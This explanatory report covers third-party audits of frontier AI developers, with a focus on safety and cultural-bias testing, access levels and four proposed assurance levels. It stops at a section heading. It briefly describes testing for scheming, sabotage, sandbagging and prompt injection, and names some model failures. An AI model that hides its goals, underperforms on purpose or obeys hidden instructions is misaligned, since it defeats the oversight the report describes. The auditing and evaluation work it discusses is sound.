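# Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI Developers for Safety and Cultural Bias

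## Audits, red-teaming and cultural bias: the basic ideas

In a third-party audit of a frontier AI developer, people the developer does not employ examine whether its models and practices are as safe and fair as it says. Frontier AI means general-purpose AI whose performance is at or close to the best available. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for such audits, sets the cutoff at one year behind the state of the art. A developer is a company that trains such a model or substantially extends what an existing one can do. A company that only builds a product on someone else's model does not count.

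Suppose a developer says that its chatbot treats people from every culture fairly. The company's own staff could check this claim, as could a bank considering buying the chatbot, a government institute, or a university group with an ordinary account. They would see different amounts of the system and have different reasons to be lenient. They might also be checking different claims, since "fairly" can mean several things. Auditing terms should distinguish these cases, but people in the field use them loosely. In *Assessing AI*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group in Washington, Bogen (2025) complains that people often use auditing, red-teaming, evaluation and assurance interchangeably.

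### Assessment, evaluation, verification, audit

Assessment is the broadest term and covers any examination of a model or a company, rigorous or casual. Even reading a developer's published test report and forming a view of it counts. Evaluation and verification are narrower kinds of assessment. Evaluation means measuring or characterising what a system does, for example by asking a chatbot two thousand questions about family life in ten languages and scoring the answers. Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true. If a developer says it ran a bias test in forty languages before release, someone can verify this by requesting the logs and counting the languages.

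An audit is a more demanding kind of assessment, in which a qualified examiner systematically gathers evidence, compares it with stated claims or standards, and reaches a conclusion that others can rely on. Brundage and colleagues propose audits that verify a developer's claims and evaluate its systems and practices. Auditors need non-public information for both tasks. Brundage and colleagues separately grade how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, using four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4).

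Under ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard that defines the vocabulary of testing and certification, requirements must exist before an audit begins, because otherwise the auditor does not know what information to collect. This matters for bias because a requirement like "treats every culture fairly" is too vague and must be translated into something specific, such as "gives the same loan advice to applicants who differ only in name". Until then, an outsider can evaluate a chatbot but cannot really audit it. The standard also uses "verification" for claims about things that have already happened and "validation" for claims about future use. A promise that a chatbot will be fair to next year's users falls under validation, and logs of past use cannot settle it.

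Buck, a member of the AI safety group Redwood Research who writes on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes generating facts (running the test) from analysing evidence (deciding what to conclude from the facts, most of which come from the company), and finds it odd that *Frontier AI Auditing* combines the two. They require different skills. Someone who writes excellent test questions in Yoruba won't necessarily be good at finding flaws in a company's risk argument. An audit of cultural fairness would probably need both kinds of expert, though they need not work for the same organisation.

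Red-teaming is trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses. A red-teamer might spend an afternoon trying to get the chatbot to produce an ethnic slur. Bogen points out that people red-team for different purposes. Those hoping to discover harms that nobody foresaw need a broad mix of testers who can try whatever they like, while those checking whether a particular safeguard holds need specialists and perhaps a fixed protocol. One slur proves that the failure is possible but doesn't show how often ordinary users would encounter it. Failing to get a slur in an afternoon is only weak evidence that the chatbot won't produce one.

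Developers do a lot of red-teaming themselves and describe some of it in a system card, a report they publish with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards. A card might state, for instance, how often the chatbot favoured one nationality over another on the developer's own questions. Because the developer chooses what to measure and report, outsiders treat the card as a source of claims to check.

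### Who counts as a third party

The terms first, second and third party describe the examiner's relation to the product. The developer's own bias team is a first party. A bank that tests a chatbot before buying it is a second party, because it has a customer's interest. A third party is a person or body independent of both the developer and its customers, such as a university laboratory with no stake in the sale. ISO/IEC still class the work as first-party if an outside consultant does it for the developer and under the developer's control.

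Sources disagree on whether an auditor under contract to the developer can count as a third party. ISO/IEC warn readers not to confuse the party numbers with the parties to a contract, so an independent firm can sign an agreement with the developer and remain a third party. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on AI audits in the European Union, classes contractors, including the "big four" accounting firms, as second parties and reserves "third party" for organisations that have no contract with the developer. This stricter definition would exclude much of the outside testing of frontier models because, as Brundage and colleagues note, developers typically give outsiders access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts.

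Government bodies are also hard to classify. ISO/IEC list regulators who enforce consumer-protection law among the representatives of users, which makes them second parties. In *Outsider Oversight*, a comparison of audit systems across industries, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) give the US Food and Drug Administration's examination of a medical AI tool as an example of a third-party audit. They also acknowledge the confusion over hired consultants, and sensibly advise readers to look at the actual arrangements of an audit. It is more useful to know who chose the auditor, who pays, and who can withhold the findings than whether the audit is called first-, second- or third-party.

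People also disagree about whether outsiders who work without the developer's help are conducting audits. Raji and colleagues credit academics, journalists and non-profit groups with exposing serious faults in AI systems, but observe that this work is not conventionally called an audit. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) takes the same position and makes formal access a condition of an audit. Many researchers who test chatbots through the public interface still call their work an audit, although strictly most of them have carried out an evaluation, which may be a very good one.

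### How much the examiner can see

With black-box access, an examiner sees only a model's inputs and outputs, as any customer does. She can ask a chatbot for career advice twice, once as Lars and once as Ibrahim, and compare the replies. Gray-box access adds some internals or records, such as the reasoning a model writes before it answers or the probabilities it assigned to possible next words. The examiner can then check whether the reasoning written before the advice mentions Ibrahim's name.

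White-box access means seeing the weights (the numbers set during training), the internals and the training data in full. She could search the training text for material about Ibrahim's country, or train a copy of the model further and see how it changes. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, gives the example of an auditor who uses the weights to check whether such extra training undermines a model's guardrails. He argues that the right depth of access depends on the question, and that intellectual property, security and privacy are all reasons not to open everything to everyone.

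These depths describe access to the model. A company also has complaint files, board minutes and employees with relevant knowledge, all of which Brundage and colleagues include among the sources an auditor might request. For cultural bias, these sources could matter as much as the weights. An auditor might learn more from two years of complaints by users in Lagos than from studying activations, the signals that pass through the network as it runs.

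An auditor's findings describe a system as it was on the day of testing. Developers keep changing deployed systems, by updating the model or rewriting the hidden instructions that accompany each user's message. Such changes are called configuration drift when they make earlier test results out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

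### What "cultural bias" can mean

A model is culturally biased when its answers or decisions systematically favour the values of particular cultures or disadvantage people from particular cultures. People use the term "cultural bias" for at least three problems, and a test for one can be useless for the others.

The values a chatbot expresses may resemble those of people in some countries much more than in others, for example on whether grown children owe their parents obedience or how large a part religion should play in public life. Researchers can compare its answers with the World Values Survey (WVS), a repeated survey of values in many countries. However, there is no agreement on how the model should answer. It could follow the majority view in the user's country, follow some average of humanity, or decline to take sides, and a model that did any one of these perfectly would fail by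 the standards of the other two. Countries are also only a rough proxy for cultures, since people within one country disagree about obedience and religion too.

Audits can also test a model's knowledge of different cultures, such as what an Ethiopian Orthodox family eats during a fast or how to open a formal letter to a Korean father-in-law. Most such questions have right and wrong answers, and people from the culture can mark them. Gaps in this knowledge amount to bias when they repeatedly affect the same cultures. They can do harm even if the model shows no hostile or lopsided opinions, for example when it gives a confident but wrong account of someone's inheritance customs.

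Cultural bias can also appear in how the model treats people from those cultures. The standard tool is the paired-prompt test, which uses two requests that are identical except for one detail, such as a name or origin, so that the examiner can trace a different answer to that detail. The Lars and Ibrahim example above was one such pair. Because a chatbot may word its reply differently each time even when nothing has changed, the examiner has to repeat the comparison many times. The standard is equal treatment, which is more widely accepted than any answer to the question about obedience, at least for decisions such as hiring and lending.

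A model could describe Korean etiquette flawlessly, express a Californian's opinions, and write equally good references for Kim and for Smith. The goals can also conflict. Suppose the developer trains the chatbot to guess a user's background from their name and answer with the values common in that country. Its answers would then be closer to the national surveys, but a paired-prompt test on the same questions would show that people with different names get different answers. Taken at face value, that result would count as discrimination. A claim of cultural fairness therefore has no definite meaning until the developer says which kind it means, and an auditor who accepts the vague claim will end up choosing the meaning herself.

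After auditors choose a definition of cultural bias, they still need to consider construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is said to measure. A model's choice among five survey options may be a poor guide to what it tells a young woman who asks for help with a quarrel at home. In tests that compare a model's responses to different names, a name can suggest religion, class and age as well as national origin, and any of these may explain a difference in the responses.

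### Why safety and bias arrived separately

Auditors began to examine bias through work on algorithmic fairness, much of it by outsiders. Raji and colleagues describe regulators, academics, journalists and law firms who exposed biased systems in hiring, tenant screening, criminal justice and public health. One well-known audit, *Gender Shades*, tested commercial face-analysis software and is associated with the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaigning research group. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had regularly tested facial recognition products for years, but according to Raji and colleagues, it began measuring differences between demographic groups only in 2019, after *Gender Shades*.

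The systems in these studies usually did one job, the groups to compare were fairly clear, and an examiner could calculate an error rate or selection rate for each group. Lawmakers can base a legal requirement on such rates, as New York City did in 2021 when it required audits of AI hiring tools. However, CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* says the law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change much.

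Safety testing of frontier models began from fears of catastrophe, such as a model helping someone mount a large cyberattack or build a biological weapon, or deceiving the people in charge of it. These disasters have not happened, so testers cannot measure past harm. They instead construct situations in which a model would display a dangerous ability if it had one. They may want access to the model before its release, or to a version with most safeguards removed, and they may have to keep their methods confidential because an attacker could use them. Such testing requires the developer's cooperation, which in the United States grew out of voluntary promises. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that under President Biden the leading companies agreed to share details of their models with a new division of the Commerce Department.

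Because of these different histories, fairness researchers are used to testing publicly available systems uninvited, whereas safety evaluators more often work by agreement and under confidentiality. *Frontier AI Auditing*, whose many authors include staff of several safety organisations, gives bias a small place. It lists biased outputs as one example of unintended system behaviour, a category that Brundage and colleagues limit to behaviour serious enough to risk large-scale harm. It is arguable whether slightly worse advice for users named Ibrahim meets that threshold. It plausibly could across hundreds of millions of conversations, but a team whose background is in cyberattack testing might not think to check for it.

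### The main actors

The developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train the models, test them first, and decide how much access outsiders get. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that these four companies, along with Nvidia and SpaceX, have told the White House they will hire external auditors by 31 December 2026.

Two governments run the best-known public testing bodies. The UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, in some cases before release. Its American counterpart, part of NIST, began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by late October 2026 was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).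 "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced draft guidance on measuring uplift, the help a model gives people beyond what they could already do. The centre is seeking comments on the draft.

CAISSI is small, with a budget that ABC News puts at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. ABC News also found that it had no permanent head in November 2026. A public body can be independent of developers and still be exposed to political pressure. Two former officials said that the administration had asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office.

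Outside government, METR, a non-profit, tests models for dangerous capabilities and has reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's own models. Apollo Research is known for testing for scheming, in which a model pursues a goal while hiding it from the people it works for. Buck classes METR's review as evidence analysis and Apollo's tests as fact generation, so the term "evaluator" covers rather different kinds of work.

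The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) campaigns for auditing and studies how to do it. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher and lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, announced it on 15 January 2026. Fortune reported the news the same day in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). AVERI plans some pilot audits, but in *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage calls it a think tank and says it is not trying to become the auditor itself. He lists current and former employees of frontier AI companies among its donors and says no donor provides most of the money. Several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have offered it free use of their models.

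Academic auditors work mainly in universities, often with only black-box access. They don't need a developer's invitation and can usually publish their prompts, so other researchers can repeat the test. However, they rarely see the training data or internal records that might explain why a model responds differently to Lars and Ibrahim.

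## What a full audit would examine

Frontier AI auditing, as Brundage and colleagues define it, did not yet exist when they published their proposal in January 2026. The fullest accounts of what such an audit should cover are therefore untested designs. Readers can check these designs for coherence and omissions, but only trials would show whether auditors who followed them would catch a dangerous or biased system.

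### Which risks to cover

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover four categories of risk. Intentional misuse is the malicious use of a system, such as for fraud, cyberattacks or building weapons. Unintended system behaviour covers serious failures, such as a system permanently deleting critical files. Information security covers theft and sabotage, such as the unauthorised copying of a model's weights or customers' data. Emergent social phenomena are harms that arise from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

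In each category, the auditor would verify the company's claims and evaluate its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Verification alone would reward developers for claiming very little. If a developer says only that it thought about safety before releasing a model, the statement may well be true, but confirming it would be of little use.

Brundage and colleagues checked the list against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures. The four categories covered everything except incidents that didn't involve frontier AI, such as those with self-driving cars, and incidents without very significant harm, such as invented citations in a machine-learning book. This check is fairly weak because it sets aside the less harmful incidents and because a catalogue can only contain failures that somebody noticed. The list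 also leaves out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI, though Brundage and colleagues do not object to others auditing for these.

### Being right about a part and wrong about the company

A lead auditor would examine a developer's models and systems, computing hardware, and governance. The review of models and systems covers the models themselves, the filters and hidden instructions around them, and the safeguards against theft. The hardware review covers how much computing power the company has, how well it protects that power, and how it uses it. If a large share is unaccounted for, the company may be hiding a training run, or it may simply keep poor records. The governance review covers who decides on a release, how the company responds to incidents, and whether staff cut corners. It also helps the auditor judge the other evidence, since a safety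 report deserves more scepticism if its author was under pressure to meet a launch date.

Brundage and colleagues insist on all three lenses because an auditor can describe one part of a company correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the whole. They call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen.

A full audit would examine more than the developer's most visible or best-behaved system. Developers run many systems, including research models, previews for partners, versions adapted for one customer, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor who tests only the flagship chatbot might find that it answers equally well in English and Swahili, but miss problems in the smaller, cheaper model that most Swahili speakers use.

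Configuration drift can make an audit's findings inaccurate even if the developer doesn't change the model's weights. For example, the developer might add a tool or route some users to another model. If it adds a filter that blocks questions about religion, last month's finding about advice to devout users no longer holds. An auditor who works on a test copy may never have seen the settings that customers get.

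Components that are safe individually can also be unsafe in combination. A model that refuses a harmful request in one chat may still help a user who splits the task across several chats. Bias can arise in the same way. Suppose an employer uses one model to summarise job applications and another to rank the summaries. The summaries are accurate, and the ranking model gives identical summaries the same score regardless of the applicant's name, so both models pass their tests. But if the first model writes slightly shorter summaries for applicants with foreign names and the second prefers longer summaries, those applicants rank lower.

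The remaining error is to check security at the wrong boundary. A company may protect its public interface well and leave its stored weights exposed. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the company's filters, so auditors who test only the public product would learn little about this danger. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies.

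### The four assurance levels

An AI Assurance Level is a grade for the audit, not the company, so an auditor working at a high assurance level could still conclude that a developer's safeguards are terrible. Brundage and colleagues are very uncertain about the costs below, and they gave the readiness dates in January 2026.

| Level | Duration | Access to models | Estimated cost | Claimed readiness |
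|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Interface to several versions, with written reasoning and word probabilities | $300,000–$600,000 | Achievable already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, at least | Gray-box access to key systems | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
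| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access, with records that reveal tampering | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, a single organisation or small team tests one system. The auditors run their own private tests for dangerous capabilities, do some red-teaming, and can switch the safety filters on and off. The company gives them an organisation chart, signed statements and a limited amount of internal material, and they interview a few key staff. They can catch dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, basic failures of safeguards, and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documents. They will miss abilities that only skilled prompting reveals, and they cannot tell whether staff do what the documents describe. They take the company's word for most things, so a company that tried to hide problems would probably succeed.

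Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some standards in other fields would not count this as an audit. They also describe AAL-1 access as black-box, although it includes the model's written reasoning and word probabilities, which their own glossary classes as gray-box. Because the labels are a little loose, anyone comparing two audits should look at the list of what the auditors saw.

AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They rerun a sample of the company's internal tests, read release checklists and decision records, and interview staff in safety, security, policy and product teams to learn how decisions were really made. They look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. They also compare statistical signatures of the tested and deployed models to check that the two are the same. This should expose negligence, cherry-picked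 test results, and gaps between policy and practice. Auditors would miss secret training runs, sophisticated fraud, and problems in areas they did not sample. An accredited organisation leads the work, brings in specialists as needed, and takes responsibility for the result.

At AAL-3, several accredited auditors stay with the company for years and may examine any system, process or decision. They follow major training runs and releases as they happen, read internal messages about safety, and use automated monitoring to spot changes that would undo earlier findings. The company is not allowed to pay them directly, and an oversight body receives their unredacted reports. The auditors should detect most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs, but they still assume that the monitoring equipment works and that at least one of them is honest and competent. Brundage and colleagues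 accept that someone who deeply distrusted the company would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high.

At AAL-4, auditors assume that the company will cheat whenever it can, an approach that comes from arms-control verification. Independent teams make unannounced visits, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. The hardware produces cryptographically signed records of what it has run. Auditors should then be able to detect even fairly small hidden training runs, though an entirely new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in the cryptography could still defeat them. Governments would probably have to take part, and one possible use is checking compliance with an agreement between the United States and China.

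Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2, as a near-term goal, for the leading companies. When Brundage and colleagues wrote, pilot audits had already reached AAL-1, and they count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first. The date for AAL-2 has passed, and it is unclear whether anyone has met it, since an audit under a confidentiality agreement might leave no public trace. They had made that date conditional on investment in standard methods and in ways to protect companies' secrets. The AAL-3 and AAL-4 dates are best read as targets, because they call AAL-3 very difficult at present and AAL-4 infeasible.

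At every level, auditors would state the conditions under which their findings hold, and the findings would lapse when those conditions change. Auditors might review governance once or twice a year and again after a major release or incident, and use automated monitoring for fast-changing behaviour. When a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors may. The board would get the full report, and the public would get a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair.

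### Compliance reviews and the Carnegie Mellon prototype

A company could commission a much smaller review, described in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025). Outsiders check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, the document that sets out how it will keep catastrophic risks at an acceptable level. They don't assess whether the framework itself is adequate. On the scale of scope in CDT (2025), which runs from exploratory through structured and focused to specific, such a review belongs near the specific end. Twelve companies had published a safety framework by May 2025, and Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had committed to commissioning reviews. Several people, including Homewood and Brundage, worked on both this design and *Frontier AI Auditing*, so the agreement between the two is not independent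 support for either.

Compliance is hard to check because the frameworks are vague. Homewood and colleagues point out that OpenAI called the risk thresholds in its first framework "speculative", and that Anthropic wrote that it "may" ask outside experts for input. Anthropic would comply with that wording whether or not it asked anyone. Homewood and colleagues suggest that reviewers turn a framework into a list of specific controls and check each one, and that companies make firmer commitments, for instance by stating when they will consult experts.

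Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing a Big Four accounting firm with an evaluation organisation such as METR. The accounting firms know how to run compliance reviews and protect secrets but have little experience of frontier AI, which the evaluation organisations can supply. With any reviewer, employees may keep quiet because they fear their managers or colleagues, and a reviewer who wants the contract renewed has an incentive to be lenient. Giving outsiders access also creates a security risk. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020.

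The value of a review depends greatly on which version a company chooses. In the most ambitious version, an accounting firm and domain experts examine technical systems and documents every year. The company publishes a summary and delays certain actions until it complies in key areas. In the minimal version, an accounting firm reads material such as public documents and organisation charts, and the company announces that a review took place. No one has to examine a model, the company doesn't have to change anything if the firm finds a breach, and outsiders would learn almost nothing.

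Neither of these designs was published with a trial. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) built and tested a prototype at Carnegie Mellon University. They call it assurance because, in their usage, an audit looks at a system's results after deployment and is rather punitive. Assurance also covers how people built the system, can begin early, and aims at improvement. Much of what Brundage and colleagues call auditing would count as assurance in this sense.

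The prototype has four parts. A responsibility matrix sets out what each group of people should do at each stage, from the first idea for a system to monitoring it in use. An interview protocol lists the questions the assessor asks each group to find out whether they did it. The assessor then uses a maturity matrix to score the process and the results against best practice, and writes up the findings and recommendations on a standard template.

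Kim and colleagues applied their method to a tool that tags documents in a large private firm and to one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts. They report early evidence that the method is usable in different organisations and finds problems particular to each system. Even perfect results would be weak evidence for a frontier audit, because the researchers were testing their own method on two tools with narrow purposes, and they call for larger and longer studies. They also define a "third party" as anyone outside the team that designs, builds and deploys the system, which might include colleagues from another department.

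The interview protocol includes questions for users and for the communities a system affects, which are useful for examining cultural bias. Brundage and colleagues list interviews with employees, executives and board members, as well as users' complaints, but not interviews with users. They say their list is incomplete, so an auditor could add user interviews, and probably should, because people who have stopped using a chatbot that misunderstands them are unlikely to file a complaint.

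### Whether bias is in scope

*Frontier AI Auditing* omits bias from the list of risks in its main text. In the glossary, Brundage and colleagues count biased outputs as unintended behaviour and mention "system bias" as a possible cause of accidents. An auditor could therefore include cultural bias, but one working from the main list would have no particular reason to think of it. A compliance review is even less likely to cover it, because safety frameworks typically deal with catastrophes.

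CDT warned in September 2026 that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most. In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) object to treating risk as an objective property of models. They argue that people choose which risks to name and measure, and that a purely technical account favours technical fixes over questions of rights and remedies. Neither criticism is aimed specifically at the AVERI proposal.

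Brundage and colleagues say in a footnote that they expect the scope of audits to change along with threats, norms and regulations, and that someone who prefers a different scope could still accept the rest of their design. This is partly convincing, because rules about access, independence and levels of confidence would serve an audit of bias as well as an audit of cyberattack risk. But scope also affects whom auditing organisations hire and train. Brundage and colleagues suggest specialist credentials in areas including alignment, cybersecurity and biosecurity, but none in fairness or cross-cultural research. They also acknowledge that much of their analysis assumes developed, largely Western countries. An organisation that had recruited using these credentials could quickly add bias to its scope, but it would need much longer to find people who could test for it.

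### An illustration: auditing a claim of cultural fairness

This example uses invented numbers and findings. A developer claims that its model "serves users from different cultures equally well." Before testing, the auditor and the developer have to agree on what this means. Suppose they choose twelve groups of users, each defined by a country and a language, and four tasks: advice on a family quarrel, a letter to a public office, an explanation of an inheritance rule, and feedback on a job application. People from each group will judge whether the answers are helpful. "Equally well" will mean that the share of helpful answers differs by no more than five percentage points between any two groups. They write this down in advance so that nobody can change the definition after seeing the results. The definition doesn't cover whose values the model expresses, which would need a separate comparison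 with national surveys.

At AAL-1, the auditor asks for access to the model versions that users get, the developer's own bias tests and results, and the guidelines that tell raters what to reward when they rate answers during training. She also asks for a written statement of where those raters live. Then she builds her own test suite and keeps it private so that the developer cannot train on it.

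She needs many answers from each group. If about 80% are helpful and she collects *n* per group, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two groups is roughly 1.96 × √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / *n*). With 500 answers per group, the margin is five points, so even if she measured no difference, she could only just rule out a gap of the size she is looking for. With 2,000, it falls to 2.5 points. Twelve groups would then require 24,000 answers. If three people rate each answer and take two minutes each, the rating takes 2,400 hours and costs $48,000 at $20 an hour, which an AAL-1 budget can cover. She actually needs somewhat more answers than this, because twelve groups make 66 pairs to compare and answers to similar questions are not fully independent.

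Raters in one country may score the model's answers more generously than raters in another. To account for this, the auditor can mix in answers written by local professionals, without identifying them, and measure how far the model's scores fall below theirs in each country. Generous raters will tend to raise both scores.

The filters are worth testing separately. If the chatbot refuses more inheritance questions in Arabic than in English, the auditor can switch the filters off and ask again. If the difference disappears, the filters were causing it. She also reads the annotator guidelines for hidden assumptions. An instruction to prefer direct, informal answers might suit Californians but make the model sound rude in Korean. At the end, she might report that she found no gap above five points on these four tasks in six weeks of testing, but she would have to add that she had not verified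 the statement about the raters.

At AAL-2, the auditor can check this by requesting the rating records, with each rater's country and language. The developer may have said truthfully that its raters came from forty countries, but the records may show that three countries supplied 85% of the ratings. To see whether this matters, she takes a thousand pairs of answers compared by raters from those three countries and asks people from other countries to compare the same pairs. If the new raters often prefer the other answer, the developer has been training the model towards the tastes of a few places. A researcher with an ordinary account could not run this test.

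The auditor also asks for every run of the developer's own bias tests, including unpublished ones, and repeats a sample of them. This would reveal whether the developer tested thirty languages and published only the best twelve. She should also draw her own samples of the training data, which may show that most of the Hausa text is poor machine translation. That would help explain a low score in Hausa, but it wouldn't establish bias by itself, since a model can do well in a language with little data.

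The auditor should interpret complaint logs carefully. Few complaints from Ethiopia could mean that users there are happy, that there are hardly any of them, or that the complaint form exists only in English. The auditor should compare the number of complaints with the number of users and try to file a complaint in Amharic. Tech Policy Press' *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* recommends that auditors verify that affected people can reach a responsible human and get a timely correction. To check this, the auditor should follow a sample of complaints to the end and interview some of the people who made them.

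The auditor also reads the records of the release decision and interviews the people who made it. Suppose her tests show that the model scores eleven points lower for Hausa speakers than for the other groups, and the minutes show that the team knew about the gap and released the model anyway. The gap alone makes the company's claim false, but the minutes show that the company had reason to know this, which should make the auditor more sceptical about its other claims. She also checks which models serve which countries, in case Hausa speakers are getting a cheaper one.

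AAL-3 would be useful because it would let her repeat the tests after each update. The chip inspections and unannounced visits of AAL-4 would add little for this claim. The most likely mistakes in assessing cultural fairness are defining "equally well" poorly and leaving the worst-served users out of the test, and she could make both even with complete access to the company.

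## How outside audits differ from a developer's own red-teaming

A developer's own staff could do much of the work in that example, and do it sooner, because they already have the rating records and complaint logs that an auditor would have to negotiate for. But a developer usually asks its red team to find faults so that engineers can fix them, whereas an auditor has to tell people outside the company how far they can rely on the developer's claims.

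### Finding a fault and supporting a general claim

Red-teamers test where they expect to find faults. If they suspect that a chatbot mocks regional accents, they may spend hours testing for that. This can turn up faults quickly, but it gives little idea of how common they are, because the prompts are unlike what most users type. An auditor who wants to support a general claim, such as "fewer than one reply in a thousand contains an ethnic slur", needs a sample of ordinary use.

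If an auditor draws *n* replies at random and finds no slurs, she can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. She therefore needs about 3,000 clean replies to support a claim that fewer than one reply in 1,000 contains a slur. On a service that sends ten million replies a day, a rate just under that limit would still mean almost 10,000 replies with slurs daily. The formula doesn't work for red-teaming, because 3,000 failed attacks are not a random sample of the service's replies. If some attacks succeed, the transcripts may be alarming but still consistent with the promised rate.

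Audits also cover controls, the procedures meant to prevent or catch failures. Suppose a developer says it never releases a model that shows a gap above five points on its bias test. Nobody can check this by chatting with the model. The auditor has to list the year's releases, ask for each one's test result, and check whether the test came before the release decision. The most informative case is a model that failed, because the auditor can see whether managers followed the rule and held it back or released it under a waiver. If no model ever failed, the auditor can confirm that staff ran the tests but has no evidence that the rule would stop a release when a launch date is at stake.

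Red-teaming can supply some of the evidence for an audit. For instance, an auditor might test a company's monitoring by asking red-teamers to attack a filter and then checking whether the monitoring staff noticed. Her conclusion would be about the monitoring.

### Four ways to organise the work

Developers can bring in outsiders without getting an audit, or even an independent opinion. The table gives the usual form of each arrangement, though contracts differ. The last column describes proposals more than current practice.

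| | Internal red team | Outside experts hired into red-teaming | Third-party assessment | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope | Developer | Developer | Assessor and developer together, or the assessor alone if uninvited | Stated claims or standards; the auditor chooses what to sample |
| Who pays | Developer, as salaries | Developer, as fees | Developer, a government or a research funder | Developer, but not directly at the highest assurance levels |
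| Access | Potentially everything | Whatever the task requires | From the public interface to unreleased versions without safeguards | Enough non-public evidence for the promised level of confidence |
| Standard applied | Company policy, or none | Company policy and the expert's judgement | The assessor's own method or the developer's | Criteria fixed beforehand |
| Who may publish | Developer | Usually the developer | Depends on the contract; the assessor, if uninvited | Auditor reports to the board and confirms a public summary |
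| Form of conclusion | List of failures and suggested fixes | List of failures and expert advice | Test results, or a critique of the developer's work | Overall conclusion with its confidence and limits |

A biologist might write questions for a developer's staff, who decide what to do with the answers, and later bring her own test and publish the result. Her independence in the second case comes from controlling both. A model card that mentions "external experts" without saying who controlled the method and the report gives readers little basis for judging how independent the experts were.

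The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier AI developers, described in August 2025 what third parties can add. They can confirm a developer's work by rerunning its tests, reviewing its methods or checking whether its conclusions follow from the results. A reviewer might question a test's construct validity, such as whether a hacking exercise measures real offensive skill or only the ability to solve puzzles. Third parties can also make the evidence more robust by testing the same safety claim with their own methods, including attacks on the safeguards. And they can supplement the developer's staff with expertise or additional people.

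The Forum counts using outside experts to supplement a developer's staff as third-party assessment, but it belongs in the table's column for hired experts because they produce tests for the developer's internal use and aren't asked to judge the developer's claims. The Forum excludes auditing from the scope of its report. It says the field needs sustainable ways to fund assessors but doesn't choose one.

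### What insiders and outsiders are good at

The Forum says third-party assessments "complement – but do not replace" internal safety work. Its reasons are sound, although the position also suits the Forum's interests as an association of developers. Insiders know how they built the system, can test unfinished versions every week, and can act on what they find. While reviewing Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's policy experts noticed that the model sometimes implicitly validated self-harm as a way of coping. Staff partly solved the problem by changing the consumer chatbot's hidden instructions before launch. An outsider could only have reported it.

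An outside auditor's report can be enough to prompt a fix if the developer is receptive. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI gave this biosecurity group access three weeks before release, including to versions without safeguards. SecureBio found that one version rarely refused requests for help in evading screening, and OpenAI then supplied another that refused them all.

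Outside auditors have less reason than the developer's staff to want a model to pass. They may also know things the staff don't, about pathogens, for example, or about how people in Lagos write to a landlord. The Forum accepts that outsiders can question assumptions that insiders have stopped noticing, but it would give them only the minimum information they need and wants to protect training data and model weights. Brundage and colleagues would first set the level of confidence an audit should provide, then require the access needed to support it. In a bias audit, these principles could lead to different decisions about access to the rating records, which are commercially sensitive but might explain the bias.

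Access can also shrink as models become more capable. Anthropic now requires outside evaluators to leave its blocking classifiers (filters that stop certain requests) on during testing. The company cites security, and a stolen or leaked model without filters would be dangerous. Evaluators therefore learn how the protected product behaves, but less about the underlying model.

Outsiders are well placed to compare companies, since a developer cannot inspect its rivals' records. But a comparison can be unfair if the test was developed against only some of the models. For example, the red-teaming company Gray Swan tests how well models resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read, using attacks that people devised in public competitions. Models that were targets in those competitions typically do worse on the test because the attacks were tailored to them, so Anthropic reports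 only on models that were not targets. An outsider comparing chatbots for cultural bias could make a similar mistake by writing all the test questions while talking to one company's model.

### What each side publishes
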